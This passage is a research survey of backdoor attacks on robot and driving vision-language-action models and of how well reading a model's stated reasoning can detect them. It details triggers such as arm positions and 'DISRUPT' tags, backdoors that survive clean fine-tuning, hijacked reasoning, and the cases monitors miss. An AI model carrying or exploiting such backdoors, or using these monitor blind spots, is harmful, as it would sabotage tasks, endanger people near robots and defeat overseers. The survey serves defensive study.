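The trigger in *State Backdoor* is the arm's position at the start of a task. The paper argues that visible triggers are unreliable because lighting, viewpoint and background change, whereas an arm usually starts from the same position wherever it is installed. The attacker supplies training data without knowing anything about the model. Someone later has to put the arm in the trigger position, and the paper suggests this could be a maintenance technician calibrating the robot.

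The researchers tested five models, including OpenVLA, π0 and SmolVLA, on five real tasks with an SO101, a small six-jointed arm. They report an attack success rate above 90%, where success means the robot fails its assigned task, and no loss of normal performance. No suspicious object appears in the camera image and the instruction does not change, so a person checking either would find nothing wrong. The attack needs an insider, which limits the threat, since a malicious technician could also sabotage the robot in simpler ways. But a slightly unusual starting position would be harder to trace back to the technician.

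#### Combined triggers and an off switch

Syeda and Elmahallawy combined the arm position with other triggers, so that no single one should be enough. One version needs the position and a faint pattern in the image. Another needs the position and the tag DISRUPT at the end of the instruction, and a third needs all three. In the versions with a tag, the attacker can replace DISRUPT with RESTORE, and the robot should then behave normally even though the physical triggers are still present. An inspector who recreated the arm position without the right tag would see nothing wrong.

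The two versions with tags had success rates of 63–71% on SmolVLA, falling to zero with RESTORE. The researchers measured these rates on 100 recorded moments from two datasets, not complete robot runs, by checking whether the first motion the model predicted was close to the attacker's failure motion. The paper also reports "perfect" clean performance, which means only that the model never predicted the failure motion on clean recordings. Its clean task completion was 83–91%, about the same as the other backdoored models in the comparison.

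The combination did not always work. On one dataset, the version that needs both the position and the image pattern had a success rate of 43% with the full trigger and 46% with only part of it. On OpenVLA in LIBERO, the versions with tags succeeded 24–50% of the time. Because OpenVLA takes no direct reading of the arm's position, the researchers had to write the position into the instruction, so this test provides little evidence about a purely physical trigger.

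It is also unclear how much RESTORE adds, because the attacker could leave out DISRUPT. Either tag would look odd to anyone reading the robot's instructions. The paper includes pictures of a real arm switching between the two behaviours, but the researchers scripted those motions and no backdoored model was involved.

### Surviving later training

Researchers disagree about whether a backdoor survives when users fine-tune the model on clean data. *BadVLA* reported that it does. A model backdoored with one LIBERO suite and then fine-tuned on another had an attack success rate between 71% and 100% on the new tasks.

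*Inject Once Survive Later* came to the opposite conclusion about BadVLA. In its tests, fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack's success rate on LIBERO to 31.7%. The paper's own attack, INFUSE, still had a success rate of 95.3%, calculated with the same formula. Without the trigger, the INFUSE model completed 95.0% of tasks, compared with 96.4% for a normal model.

INFUSE assumes that the attacker controls a base model before its release but never sees the user's data. The study found that fine-tuning changed the parts of the model that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that output motions and read the arm's position. INFUSE stores the backdoor in the parts that hardly change, so the user's fine-tuning leaves it mostly intact.

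This does not fully explain why BadVLA did so badly, because its backdoor is also in the image-processing part of the model. The reason may be how each team carried out the later fine-tuning. BadVLA's method keeps the image-processing part frozen once the backdoor is in place, and if its later fine-tuning did the same, the backdoor would naturally survive. An independent comparison of the two attacks under the same fine-tuning procedure would help settle this.

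The INFUSE team also tested its attack on a Franka arm. The tasks were knocking over an object, covering one with a towel and putting one in a box, with everyday objects as triggers. After clean fine-tuning, INFUSE succeeded 79.8% of the time on average and BadVLA 36.6%. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore doesn't reliably remove backdoors, even if it weakens some of them.

### Backdoors in planners that direct robots

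In some robots, a language model reads the instruction and writes a plan or a short program, and separate controllers turn it into motion. An attacker can backdoor the planner without changing the controllers. BALD, a set of attacks that Jiao and colleagues described in 2024, targets planners for driving and household robots. Its triggers include particular words in the instruction, particular scenes, and doctored text that the planner retrieves from a database.

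An attacker can plant a contextual backdoor through the planner's prompt, without changing its weights. Developers often include a few worked examples in the prompt to show the planner how to write its programs. An attacker who tampers with these examples can make the planner write code that looks correct but contains a defect that takes effect when a certain object appears in front of the robot. This stretches the usual definition of a backdoor, because the hidden behaviour is in the prompt and the resulting program rather than in a trained model.

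A planner's trigger can be as ordinary as a VLA's. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) uses physical objects as triggers for models that interpret road scenes. It contrasts this with an earlier attack on vision-language models, in which the attacker had to insert a specially computed noise pattern into the image file.

A planner backdoor usually has to change the plan to change the robot's behaviour. The altered plan is text or code, so a reasoning monitor has something to check, as with the simulated household robots that Zhan and colleagues attacked. Most of the VLAs in the studies above provide no such text.

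### Tests on real robots and the limits of the evidence

The table shows the main results for VLAs. The attack results count different things.

| Attack | Model and main test | Success without the trigger | Result with the trigger | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 93–100% | Robot completes 0–5% of tasks | 36.6% after clean fine-tuning, as measured by the INFUSE team |
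| GoBA, Zhou and colleagues | π0 and OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0 87–99%, OpenVLA 59–93% | Attacker's goal reached: π0 97.0%, OpenVLA 58.4% | Simulation only |
| BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues | Three models, LIBERO | 61–88% | Attacker's goal reached: 48–75% | Attacker's goal reached: 50% |
| DropVLA, Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO | About 99% of a clean model's rate | Gripper opens in time: 98.7–99.8% | 20% |
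| *State Backdoor* | Five models, SO101 arm | No loss reported | Main test was on the real arm | Task fails: over 90% |
| Suppressible triggers, Syeda and Elmahallawy | SmolVLA, recorded data | 83–91% | First motion matches the attacker's: 63–71% | Scripted demonstration only |
| INFUSE, *Inject Once Survive Later* | OpenVLA, LIBERO, after clean fine-tuning | 92–98% | 95.3% by the *BadVLA* formula | 79.8% |

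Most of this evidence comes from LIBERO and a few open models, especially OpenVLA. LIBERO scenes are simulated tabletops with a limited set of objects, and the camera, lighting and layout vary far less than in a home or a factory. Li and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had tested most earlier attacks only on OpenVLA in simulation. Later studies added other models and physical robot arms, but the physical tests still involve a few tabletop tasks in a laboratory.

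The results on real robots range from 20% to over 90%, partly because the attacks are scored differently. *State Backdoor* and INFUSE count an attack as successful when the robot fails its task. BackdoorVLA requires the arm to complete a different task, and DropVLA requires the gripper to open on cue. The camera may also matter. The INFUSE robot used a single external camera, so a mug on the table would stay in roughly the same part of the image, which avoids the problem Xu and colleagues blamed for their low score.

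In all these studies, the researchers planted the backdoor in their own copy of a model, chose the trigger and arranged the scene. The results show what a backdoor can do once it is in place, but not how many published robot models or datasets contain one.

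## How far a robot's stated reasoning drives its actions

Most of the VLAs in these attack studies write nothing before they move, but some newer models for robots and cars write a short plan first. Reading the plan helps a monitor only if the plan is related to the motion that follows. How closely the two are related depends on the model's design and training.

### Three designs

The simplest design, which OpenVLA and π0 use, has no text at all.

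Other models produce text and an action separately from the same internal representation of the scene, so the action does not depend on the text. A driving model of this kind might write "slowing for a pedestrian" while a different part of the network calculates how hard to brake. The car would brake just as hard if the sentence were deleted. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, points out that such text may explain an action after the fact without having determined it.

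The driving model ORION comes close to this design. Its planner works from an embedding, a list of numbers the language model produces, rather than from the written words (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*). The text may still have some influence, because the language model writes it before producing the embedding.

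In the text-first design, the model writes its reasoning and then passes it to the action decoder, which produces the motion. The decoder also receives the image and the instruction.

```
No text        image, instruction ------------------> action

Text beside    image, instruction --+---------------> action
                                    |
                                    +---> text

Text first     image, instruction --+---------------> action
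                                    |                   ^
                                    +---> text ---------+
```

The long arrow in the bottom drawing is the direct path. It also appears in the formula that Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, give for the text-first design:

P(A, R | V, L) = P(R | V, L) × P(A | V, L, R)

V is the camera image, L the instruction, R the reasoning text and A the action. The first factor is the probability of writing a particular text, and the second is the probability of choosing a particular action given that text. The image appears in both factors. If it could affect the action only through the text, the second factor would be P(A | R).

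A robot whose action decoder received only the model's text would work badly, because words like "grasp the blue cup" do not give the cup's position to within a few millimetres. The decoder also needs the image, and an attacker can exploit that connection. Suppose a backdoor makes the gripper open when a red mug is in view. The model could still write "carry the cup to the plate" while the decoder, which receives the same image, opens the gripper. Nothing in the text-first design prevents this. A trigger can also change the action by changing the text, in which case a monitor reading the text could detect it.

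### Policies that write before they act

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) brought the text-first design to robotics with embodied chain of thought, in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used other trained models to annotate existing robot recordings with the plan, the current subtask, the next motion and relevant visual features. They then trained a VLA to predict this text, followed directly by the action.

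One aim was to let a person inspect and correct the plan. When the researchers rewrote the text to reflect human feedback, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%, as Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) recount in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, so the text could clearly affect that robot's actions. However, the feedback corrected ordinary mistakes made under a correct instruction, and the policy had no hidden behaviour competing with the correction.

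DeepThinkVLA, a more recent example, first writes text that names the objects on the table, gives their rough positions and states the next subtask. It then produces ten motions, or 70 numbers, at once, and each number can draw on the image, the instruction and the text. Yin and colleagues had a large commercial model write the training text for key moments in each recording and a smaller model fill in the rest. In both DeepThinkVLA and embodied chain of thought, the model learned its reasoning from text that other models added to finished recordings, so that text gives plausible reasons for a motion but doesn't record how anyone chose it.

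In driving, the most studied example is Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It writes a brief "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to its cause, such as slowing down because of a speed bump. A second network, the action expert, then produces the car's path for the next six seconds, using stored internal values for the images, the car's recent motion and the reasoning. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert can draw on all of these values at every layer. The images and recent motion can therefore influence the car's path at every layer without going through the written reasoning.

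### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that reflects the decision

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of stated reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. A manufacturer may be satisfied with functional reasoning, but monitoring requires faithful reasoning.

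In the DeepThinkVLA experiments, almost all of the benefit of reasoning text came from learning to write it rather than from having it available when the robot acted. A version that Yin and colleagues trained by imitation without any reasoning text completed 92.7% of LIBERO tasks. A version trained with the text completed 96.8%, and it still completed 96.5% when they hid the text from it during the test.

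The text did have some effect, though. When the researchers replaced it with random reasoning, success fell to 85.1% overall and to 60.2% in the LIBERO-Goal suite. All ten tasks in that suite take place in the same scene, so the image does not show which one the robot should do. Trinh and colleagues also found that replacing the text steers this model's arm to some extent.

The robot therefore performs almost as well with no text but much worse with wrong text, probably because the decoder can work from the image and instruction alone but also uses the text when it is present. This is a problem for a monitor that reads the text. If the decoder can complete 96.5% of tasks with no text, a backdoor can presumably produce a complete motion without support from the text.

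Yin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes the reasoning matter more. When they changed the arm's joint limits, success fell by 32.0 percentage points in the version trained only by imitation, about the same as the 31.6-point fall in π0-fast, which writes no text. After reinforcement learning, the fall was 24.4 points with the text visible and 27.7 with it hidden, so the text made a small difference, about 3 points. Their tests on a physical robot used only imitation training.

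Nvidia's researchers also found that imitation can leave text and action inconsistent, because it trains the model to reproduce both without checking that they agree. They therefore added a reward for agreement. Software converts the predicted path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match and 0 otherwise. Combined with rewards for good reasoning and good driving, the agreement reward raised consistency by 37%.

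A robot's stated reasoning can agree with its action without being faithful, meaning without influencing that action. For example, a self-driving car may write "stopping for the light" and stop because the image of a red light caused both. The reward for agreement would be 1 even if the text had no effect on the brakes.

A robot arm's actions can also depart from its stated reasoning. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) note that most text-first models receive the reasoning as context but are not explicitly trained to carry it out. The arm may then correctly plan to pick up the soup but grasp the cream cheese. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, try to catch such mismatches while the robot is running.

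### Comparing good reasoning with good driving

If the stated reasoning determined the action, better reasoning should usually come with better driving. Foutter and colleagues checked this on 200 scenes with two versions of Alpamayo, one trained only by imitation and one also trained by reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at the camera image and the reasoning text from each version, and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then compared these judgements with the relative accuracy of the two predicted paths.

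The link between stated reasoning and actions was weak. Steering accuracy improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the reinforcement-learning version's reasoning. But it also improved in some groups where neither text fitted the scene, and when the annotator preferred the older version's text. When the two texts were alike, the improvement for speed was similar whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene. The study is small and relies on human judgement of text quality, and some of its groups contain few scenes.

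*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It tested models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in real traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. It also compared the models' predicted paths with 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. A model's score on the questions did not predict its score on the paths. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and 4 of the 13 models did worse than random guessing.

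Neither comparison can show whether the text causes the action. A model might closely follow its own bad reasoning, or drive well without using its good reasoning. To test for causation, researchers have to change the text, keep everything else the same and see whether the action changes.

### Changing the text and watching the action

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning written by four driving models (Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION), then had each model predict a path from the edited text and the same camera images. Some edits reversed the decision, such as changing a plan to steer left around a stopped truck into a plan to steer right. Others replaced the decision with one from a different scene.

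Any change of wording can disturb a model a little, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after the paraphrase

If reversing the stated decision moved the robot's path by 50 centimetres and a paraphrase moved it by 30 centimetres, only the 20-centimetre difference would count as an effect of meaning.

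Changing the meaning of the reasoning text had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. This held across benchmarks and models, including Alpamayo-1.5, which had received reinforcement learning, unlike the version of Alpamayo-R1 in this test. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so the text may still matter. The car's recent motion may also limit how much any text can change its path over the next few seconds. Even so, a monitor that relied on this text would be checking something that only weakly influences the car.

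Stated reasoning can have a much stronger influence on actions in other models. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested GraspVLA, a model that picks up objects. They paired the reasoning it had produced for one object with an instruction to pick up another. GraspVLA completed the reasoning's task in 94.2% of trials and the instruction's task in none. In two other robot models, MolmoAct and InstructVLA, the reasoning and the instruction had roughly equal influence.

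GraspVLA's reasoning consists of boxes around the target object in the camera images, followed by a position and angle for the grasp, rather than sentences. This probably explains much of the result, since a box specifies where the arm should go far more exactly than a sentence does. The result is encouraging for monitoring that checks the box against the instruction, but it does not rule out a backdoor on the direct path from image to action. The test made the reasoning conflict with the instruction but not with the image, which the decoder still received. A policy could therefore ignore a conflicting instruction and still respond to a trigger object on the table.

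### Training a driving model to match its words

Foutter and colleagues also tried to make reasoning more faithful through training. They define the ideal as a chain:

camera image → scene description → justification → decision → path

In this ideal, each step depends only on the one before it, so there is no direct path from the camera to the car's action. If someone changed the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car would turn right whatever the camera showed.

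Testing for this would mean editing the text repeatedly during training, which the researchers consider impractical. They instead check a weaker condition, that the two steps in each of five pairs are consistent with each other. Four of the pairs are neighbouring steps in the chain, and the fifth is the justification and the path.

A learned critic named Pinocchio makes the judgement. To train it, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label pairs as consistent or inconsistent, including some with contradictions they had planted. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers then trained a smaller vision-language model on these labels, and it reached 87% balanced accuracy, which weights the consistent and inconsistent classes equally.

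The researchers used the critic's scores as a reward for their own driving planner. The table shows the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

| Reward after imitation training | All five pairs consistent | Justification matches path | Path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 |
| Path accuracy only | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 |
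| A judge that compares the text with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 64.8% | 4.28 |
| Pinocchio and path accuracy | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 |

Training with Pinocchio more than doubled the share of fully consistent outputs and slightly reduced path accuracy. But Gemini supplied the critic's training labels and also scored the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent. Even rewarding path accuracy alone, with no reward for the text, raised consistency by 16 points. One explanation is that sensible paths match sensible text more often, whether or not one causes the other.

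The researchers then used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio gave an appropriate reason and a matching response in 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of only about two of the 66 scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasoning was that it would yield to a cyclist, but it did not slow down.

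Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could pass every consistency check and still compute its action without using the text. Backdoors add another problem, because this training covers only the scenes the developer has, and a developer who does not know the trigger is unlikely to have scenes that contain it. A policy could learn to match its actions to its words in all of those scenes and still fail to do so when the trigger appears.

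### Reasoning that nobody can read

Developers also have reasons to drop the reasoning text altogether, including speed. DeepThinkVLA took eight times as long to produce an action with written reasoning as without it, and omitting the reasoning lowered its success rate on LIBERO by only 0.3 percentage points.

Language is a poor fit for motor control. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that a step such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many action chunks and gives little guidance about the motion the robot needs now. Exact distances and angles are also hard to express in words.

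Their model reasons in "continuous thoughts", which are lists of numbers that it never turns into words. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the right action from the same numbers. This step, which the researchers call verification, only shows that another network can use the numbers, and it gives a person nothing to check. On two real robots, the model's success rate on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than π0.5's.

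The action decoder in this model still receives the camera image directly, so a trigger could act through that path or through the continuous thoughts. Neither would leave any text for a monitor to read. Zhang and colleagues list two other recent models, LaRA-VLA and LaST₀, that keep their reasoning in hidden numerical states. The driving survey raises a related concern that a fast model trained to absorb written reasoning into such states may keep the better performance but lose whatever connection there was between the reasons and the action.

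Some models reason in images instead of text. *CoT-VLA* (2025) describes a model that predicts an image of the scene a few moments ahead, then produces motions to bring that scene about. A person could notice the wrong object in the gripper in this image, but software that searches text for suspicious plans could not use it.

| Model | What it produces before the action | What a monitor could check |
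|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, π0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| DeepThinkVLA | Scene description and next subtask | Text |
| InstructVLA | List of subtasks | Text |
| Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 | Driving decision and its cause | Text |
| AutoVLA | Structured reasoning about the scene | Text |
| ORION | Questions and answers about the scene | Text, though the planner works from an embedding |
| GraspVLA | Boxes around the target and a grasp position | Boxes drawn on the image |
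| MolmoAct | Depth estimates and a planned path in the image | A path drawn on the image |
| CoT-VLA | Predicted future image | An image |
| Continuous Reasoning | Lists of numbers | No readable reasoning |

The first row still describes much of the field. Yin and colleagues also class Nvidia's first GR00T model as a policy that goes straight from observation to action. They place π0.5 among models that separate planning from execution, but the part that produces its motions doesn't reason explicitly.

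All of this evidence comes from models that researchers can inspect and edit. It does not show whether proprietary systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics or Figure's Helix give customers readable reasoning. Even when a model writes text internally, customers can monitor it only if the supplier shares it.

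## What reading the stated reasoning can and cannot catch

Take the earlier example of a robot that is carrying a cup to a plate when a red mug comes into view and a backdoor opens its gripper. If the robot writes its reasoning before each motion, a reasoning monitor could find any of three things in the text:

- The text reveals the behaviour. The model writes that it has seen a red mug and will now let go of the cup.
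- The text contradicts the action. The model writes that it is carrying the cup to the plate, and the gripper opens.
- The text is harmless or absent. The model writes "continue with the task", which fits almost any motion, or it writes nothing.

When an agent's stated reasoning reveals the backdoored behaviour, a monitor can catch it by reading the reasoning alone. If the reasoning contradicts the action, the monitor can detect the mismatch only if it also has access to the action. If the reasoning is harmless or missing, it gives the monitor no reason to raise an alarm.

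### Text that reveals the behaviour

In BEAT (ICLR 2026), Zhan and colleagues attacked simulated household robots, which wrote about the trigger before acting on it. In one simulator, the trigger was a kitchen knife, and the attacker wanted the robot to pick it up and put it on the sofa. In the other, the trigger was a vase, and the attacker wanted the robot to pick it up and drop it on the floor.

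Robots running two open models, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3, reached the attacker's goal in 59.2–80.8% of triggered scenarios. With GPT-4o, where the researchers could apply only the first part of their training method, the rate was 32.4% in knife scenarios and 55.8% in vase scenarios. The backdoor also worked in unfamiliar surroundings, activating 92.3% of the time when the researchers put knives in bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets. None of these robots was very capable. The backdoored open models completed only 18–34% of their normal tasks, slightly more than the same models after fine-tuning on clean data alone.

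When the backdoor activates, the model writes sentences such as "I see a knife in the environment, which satisfies the KNIFE law." The user never mentioned a knife law, so a person or second model reading this would have good reason to stop the robot. They would usually have time to do so, because the attacker's plan took nine actions on average.

Zhan and colleagues used this text to count how often the backdoor activated by mistake. The fully trained open models never wrote it without the trigger, so a monitor searching for the same wording would have raised no false alarms. However, a real monitor would not know the wording in advance, and they did not test one.

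A detector that sorts the model's internal activations into two groups flagged 45% of backdoor actions and 35% of normal ones, so the model's stated reasoning was probably a much better signal. Reading that reasoning could also catch attacks that fail. In the knife simulator, the backdoor sometimes activated but the robot got stuck while moving around or grasping. These runs count as failed attacks, even though the model may already have written about the knife.

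The model probably learned to mention the knife law from the attacker's training examples. It could move a knife to a sofa without mentioning the law, so other backdoors may not produce a similar sentence for a monitor to catch.

### A hijacked answer that looks like a correction

Stated reasoning can also show a change of plan that doesn't look suspicious. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is about backdoors in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. When the image contains the trigger, the model starts by reasoning correctly, then writes something like "Wait, let me think" and switches to the attacker's answer. Models without a backdoor also correct themselves this way, so neither the wording nor the switch proves that anything is wrong.

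The study compared two monitors that judge whether the reasoning supports the final answer. One is a language model that reads the question and the reasoning, and the other is a vision-language model that also receives the image. The study's own detector, InertiaGuard, uses the probabilities the backdoored model assigns to its words and answers. Each column of the table shows detection rates averaged over four attacks and two sets of questions, at a target false alarm rate of 5%. The familiar questions resemble those used to plant the backdoors.

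| Detector | What it uses | Familiar questions | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Question and reasoning | 56% | 10% |
| Vision-language model | Question, reasoning and image | 91% | 35% |
| InertiaGuard | The backdoored model's own probabilities | 97% | 90% |

The monitor did much better when it could see the image. A monitor that reads "the sign is a speed limit" can catch the error only if it can see the stop sign, so a robot's monitor should probably have access to the camera as well as the text. Even with the image, the monitor did badly on the new questions, which came from collections of visual mathematics and university-level problems. Models probably make more ordinary mistakes on hard questions, which makes normal reasoning harder to tell from hijacked reasoning.

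#### How the belief-tracking detector works

InertiaGuard pauses at the end of each sentence of reasoning, adds a cue asking for the answer, and records how likely the model considers each option. For any stretch of reasoning, it then calculates

belief inertia = H − B

H is the total uncertainty in the choice of words. It adds up the entropy at each word, which is high when many next words are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. B measures how far the model's belief in the answers moved. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

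B = Σ p(after) × ln(p(after) / p(before))

Suppose the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 95% and "speed limit" 5%. One sentence later, the figures are 2% and 98%. Then

B = 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.95) ≈ 2.8

If the model was unsure what to write in that sentence, H might be 6, and the belief inertia would be about 3.2. If it wrote the sentence as though reciting it, H might be 0.5 and the belief inertia about −2.3. The detector flags reasoning that contains a stretch with unusually low belief inertia.

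This works because a model should not be able to predict a change in the probability it gives an answer. If it has a 90% chance of writing a sentence that will raise its probability for "speed limit" to 98%, that probability should already be at least 0.9 × 0.98, or 88%. In the example it was 5%. Zhang, Wei and colleagues proved that belief inertia cannot fall below zero if the model always writes its most likely next word and its probabilities are consistent in this sense. Real models only roughly meet these conditions, so the researchers set the alarm threshold from 50 clean examples.

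Ordinary reasoning can also have low belief inertia, for instance when a model does simple arithmetic with numbers it has already read from the image. To avoid false alarms from such steps, the detector checks only stretches of reasoning where at least one word depends strongly on the image. It finds these words by replacing the image with a black frame and measuring how much the model's predictions change. Without this filter, the detection rate on new kinds of question fell from 90% to 79%.

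The researchers also tried five attacks designed to defeat the detector. Its detection rate stayed between 78% and 97%, and its AUC between 0.86 and 0.99.

InertiaGuard needs the model's word probabilities, so a customer who receives only text could not use it. It was tested on answering questions, not on controlling robots. A robot's reasoning rarely ends in a choice between four options, although a developer could perhaps track the probability the model assigns to each object it might pick up next. The method would still miss a trigger that changed the robot's motion without changing those probabilities.

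### Text that contradicts the action

A monitor can compare what the model writes with what it does and look for mismatches. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build ReAgent, a defence described in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*. ReAgent protects software agents, which are language models that operate a computer and write a short "thought" before each command.

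ReAgent makes two checks. While the agent works, ReAgent checks whether each command fits the thought before it. If the agent writes that it needs to find a file and then issues a command to delete several, ReAgent raises an alarm. After the task, ReAgent gives the model the agent's thoughts without the user's instruction, asks it to reconstruct the instruction, and compares the result with the real one. If the user asked for an error message in a log file and the reconstructed instruction includes deleting files, ReAgent also raises an alarm.

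Li, Liang and colleagues argue that this puts the attacker in a dilemma. If a backdoor changes only the commands, they will not match the thoughts, and the first check can catch the mismatch. If the attacker also changes the thoughts to match the commands, the thoughts will point to a different instruction from the one given, and the second check can catch that.

The researchers tested both kinds of backdoor on three tasks. In file management, the trigger ".txt" made the agent delete text files. In database work, the word "update" made it delete rows. In online shopping, the word "sneaker" made it buy Adidas shoes. The table shows the share of attacks that ReAgent missed with each model and the range of false alarm rates.

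| Task | What the backdoor changes | Missed, GPT-3.5 | Missed, Mistral 7B | Missed, Llama 3 8B | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Thoughts and commands | 24% | 30% | 28% | 4–5% |
| Files | Commands only | 44% | 47% | 24% | 3–6% |
| Database | Thoughts and commands | 4% | 6% | 10% | 6–8% |
| Database | Commands only | 2% | 14% | 33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | Thoughts and commands | 12% | 16% | 37% | 16–24% |
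| Shopping | Commands only | 10% | 21% | 48% | 12–22% |

ReAgent missed an average of 19% of the backdoors that changed the agent's thoughts and 27% of those that changed only its commands. It missed 2–4% of attacks on database work with GPT-3.5, but up to 48% on shopping with Llama 3. The other defences tested missed at least 46% in every setting. With the newer GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks on the file task and had a 6% false alarm rate.

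False alarms often came from small differences in wording. For example, the model might treat a user's request for something "below $40.00" as different from a reconstructed instruction containing the phrase "within my price range". In one comparison, asking the model to explain its verdicts cut false alarms from 38% to 6% and missed attacks from 14% to 10%.

The shopping attack shows a gap in the dilemma. A user who asks for sneakers and gets Adidas sneakers got what they asked for. The backdoor stopped the agent from comparing brands fairly, but neither its stated thought nor the purchase conflicts with the instruction. Li, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent has difficulty with such cases. The robot told to clear the kitchen table raises the same problem, because picking up the knife is part of its job.

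#### Why the checks are harder to use on a robot

ReAgent uses the backdoored model to check itself. The researchers assume that the model keeps its general ability to analyse text, since nobody would use it otherwise. But it may still misjudge its own actions, especially since the instruction it uses for the comparison still contains the trigger word. A robot's owner could use a separate, trusted model for the check, but would then have to run two models.

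Timing is a bigger problem, because the second check runs only after the agent has finished. An administrator may be able to restore database rows from a backup if a software agent deletes them, but finding out after a robot has dropped a pan of hot oil does not help much.

The check on individual steps could run before each motion, but software would first have to translate the robot's action from a list of numbers into something like "the hand is moving left and the gripper is opening" so that a monitor could compare it with the stated reasoning. A command to delete files is already readable. An opening gripper is easy to translate, but it is harder to tell from a few centimetres of motion whether the arm is going to the soup or to the cookies.

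Policies without a backdoor also often contradict their stated reasoning. In the driving study by Foutter and colleagues, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the planner's justification did not match its path would have raised false alarms in more than half of all scenes. It would still have done so in 29% of scenes after the planner was trained with a reward for consistency. This kind of monitoring therefore needs a policy that normally does what it writes, and many current robot policies don't.

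### Behaviour that needs no written reasoning

A model trained to write down its reasoning may still write something harmless, or nothing, when its backdoor is triggered. Whether it has to write anything about the trigger depends on how much thinking the behaviour takes.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, gives two reasons why stated reasoning might reveal misbehaviour. The task may be too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps, or the model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

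Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a network design that has to write text to solve hard tasks. A transformer processes each word through a fixed number of layers, and results pass only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation takes more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result and process it again from the first layer. People can usually understand this text because the models learned from human writing.

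Opening a gripper when a red mug appears is far below this limit, because the model only has to recognise an object and produce one response, which it can do in a single pass. The attacks on OpenVLA and π0 described earlier show this, since neither model writes anything. The box-moving attack on π0 also shows that a robot can switch to a completely different task without written reasoning.

A robot may also need to write down less than a software agent because it can see its progress in its surroundings. A policy that sees a knife in its gripper can learn to carry it to the sofa without a written plan, since the image shows which step comes next. BEAT's nine-step plan could therefore be a series of simple reactions to what the model sees, even though the model wrote about the plan.

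Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need no reasoning. They expect monitoring to work best against harms that take planning, such as an AI system secretly copying itself to another computer. A learned reflex takes little or no planning, so monitoring is less likely to catch it.

#### Necessary text can still leave out the cause

A backdoor in a robot model may not show up in the model's written reasoning, even though some robot tasks require a written plan. For example, a model that has to find ingredients in several cupboards and cook them in order might fail without one.

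*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in language models. It starts from a 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues that if a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, a monitor should be able to find what influenced that answer, because the text has to contain the real computation. If the model can answer without written reasoning, the text may be an explanation of an answer it already had.

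Bürger and colleagues think this division into necessary and unnecessary text is too coarse, and replace it with four levels:

- Level 0: the model could give the answer without the text.
- Level 1: the model needs the text to reach the answer, but the influence the monitor is looking for can enter separately.
- Level 2: the influence cannot enter separately from the written computation.
- Level 3: the model needs several consecutive processing steps devoted mainly to that influence.

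The example given for level 1 is a medical diagnosis. A model may have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing before it can reach a diagnosis. It can then account for the patient's age in a single pass, without writing anything about age.

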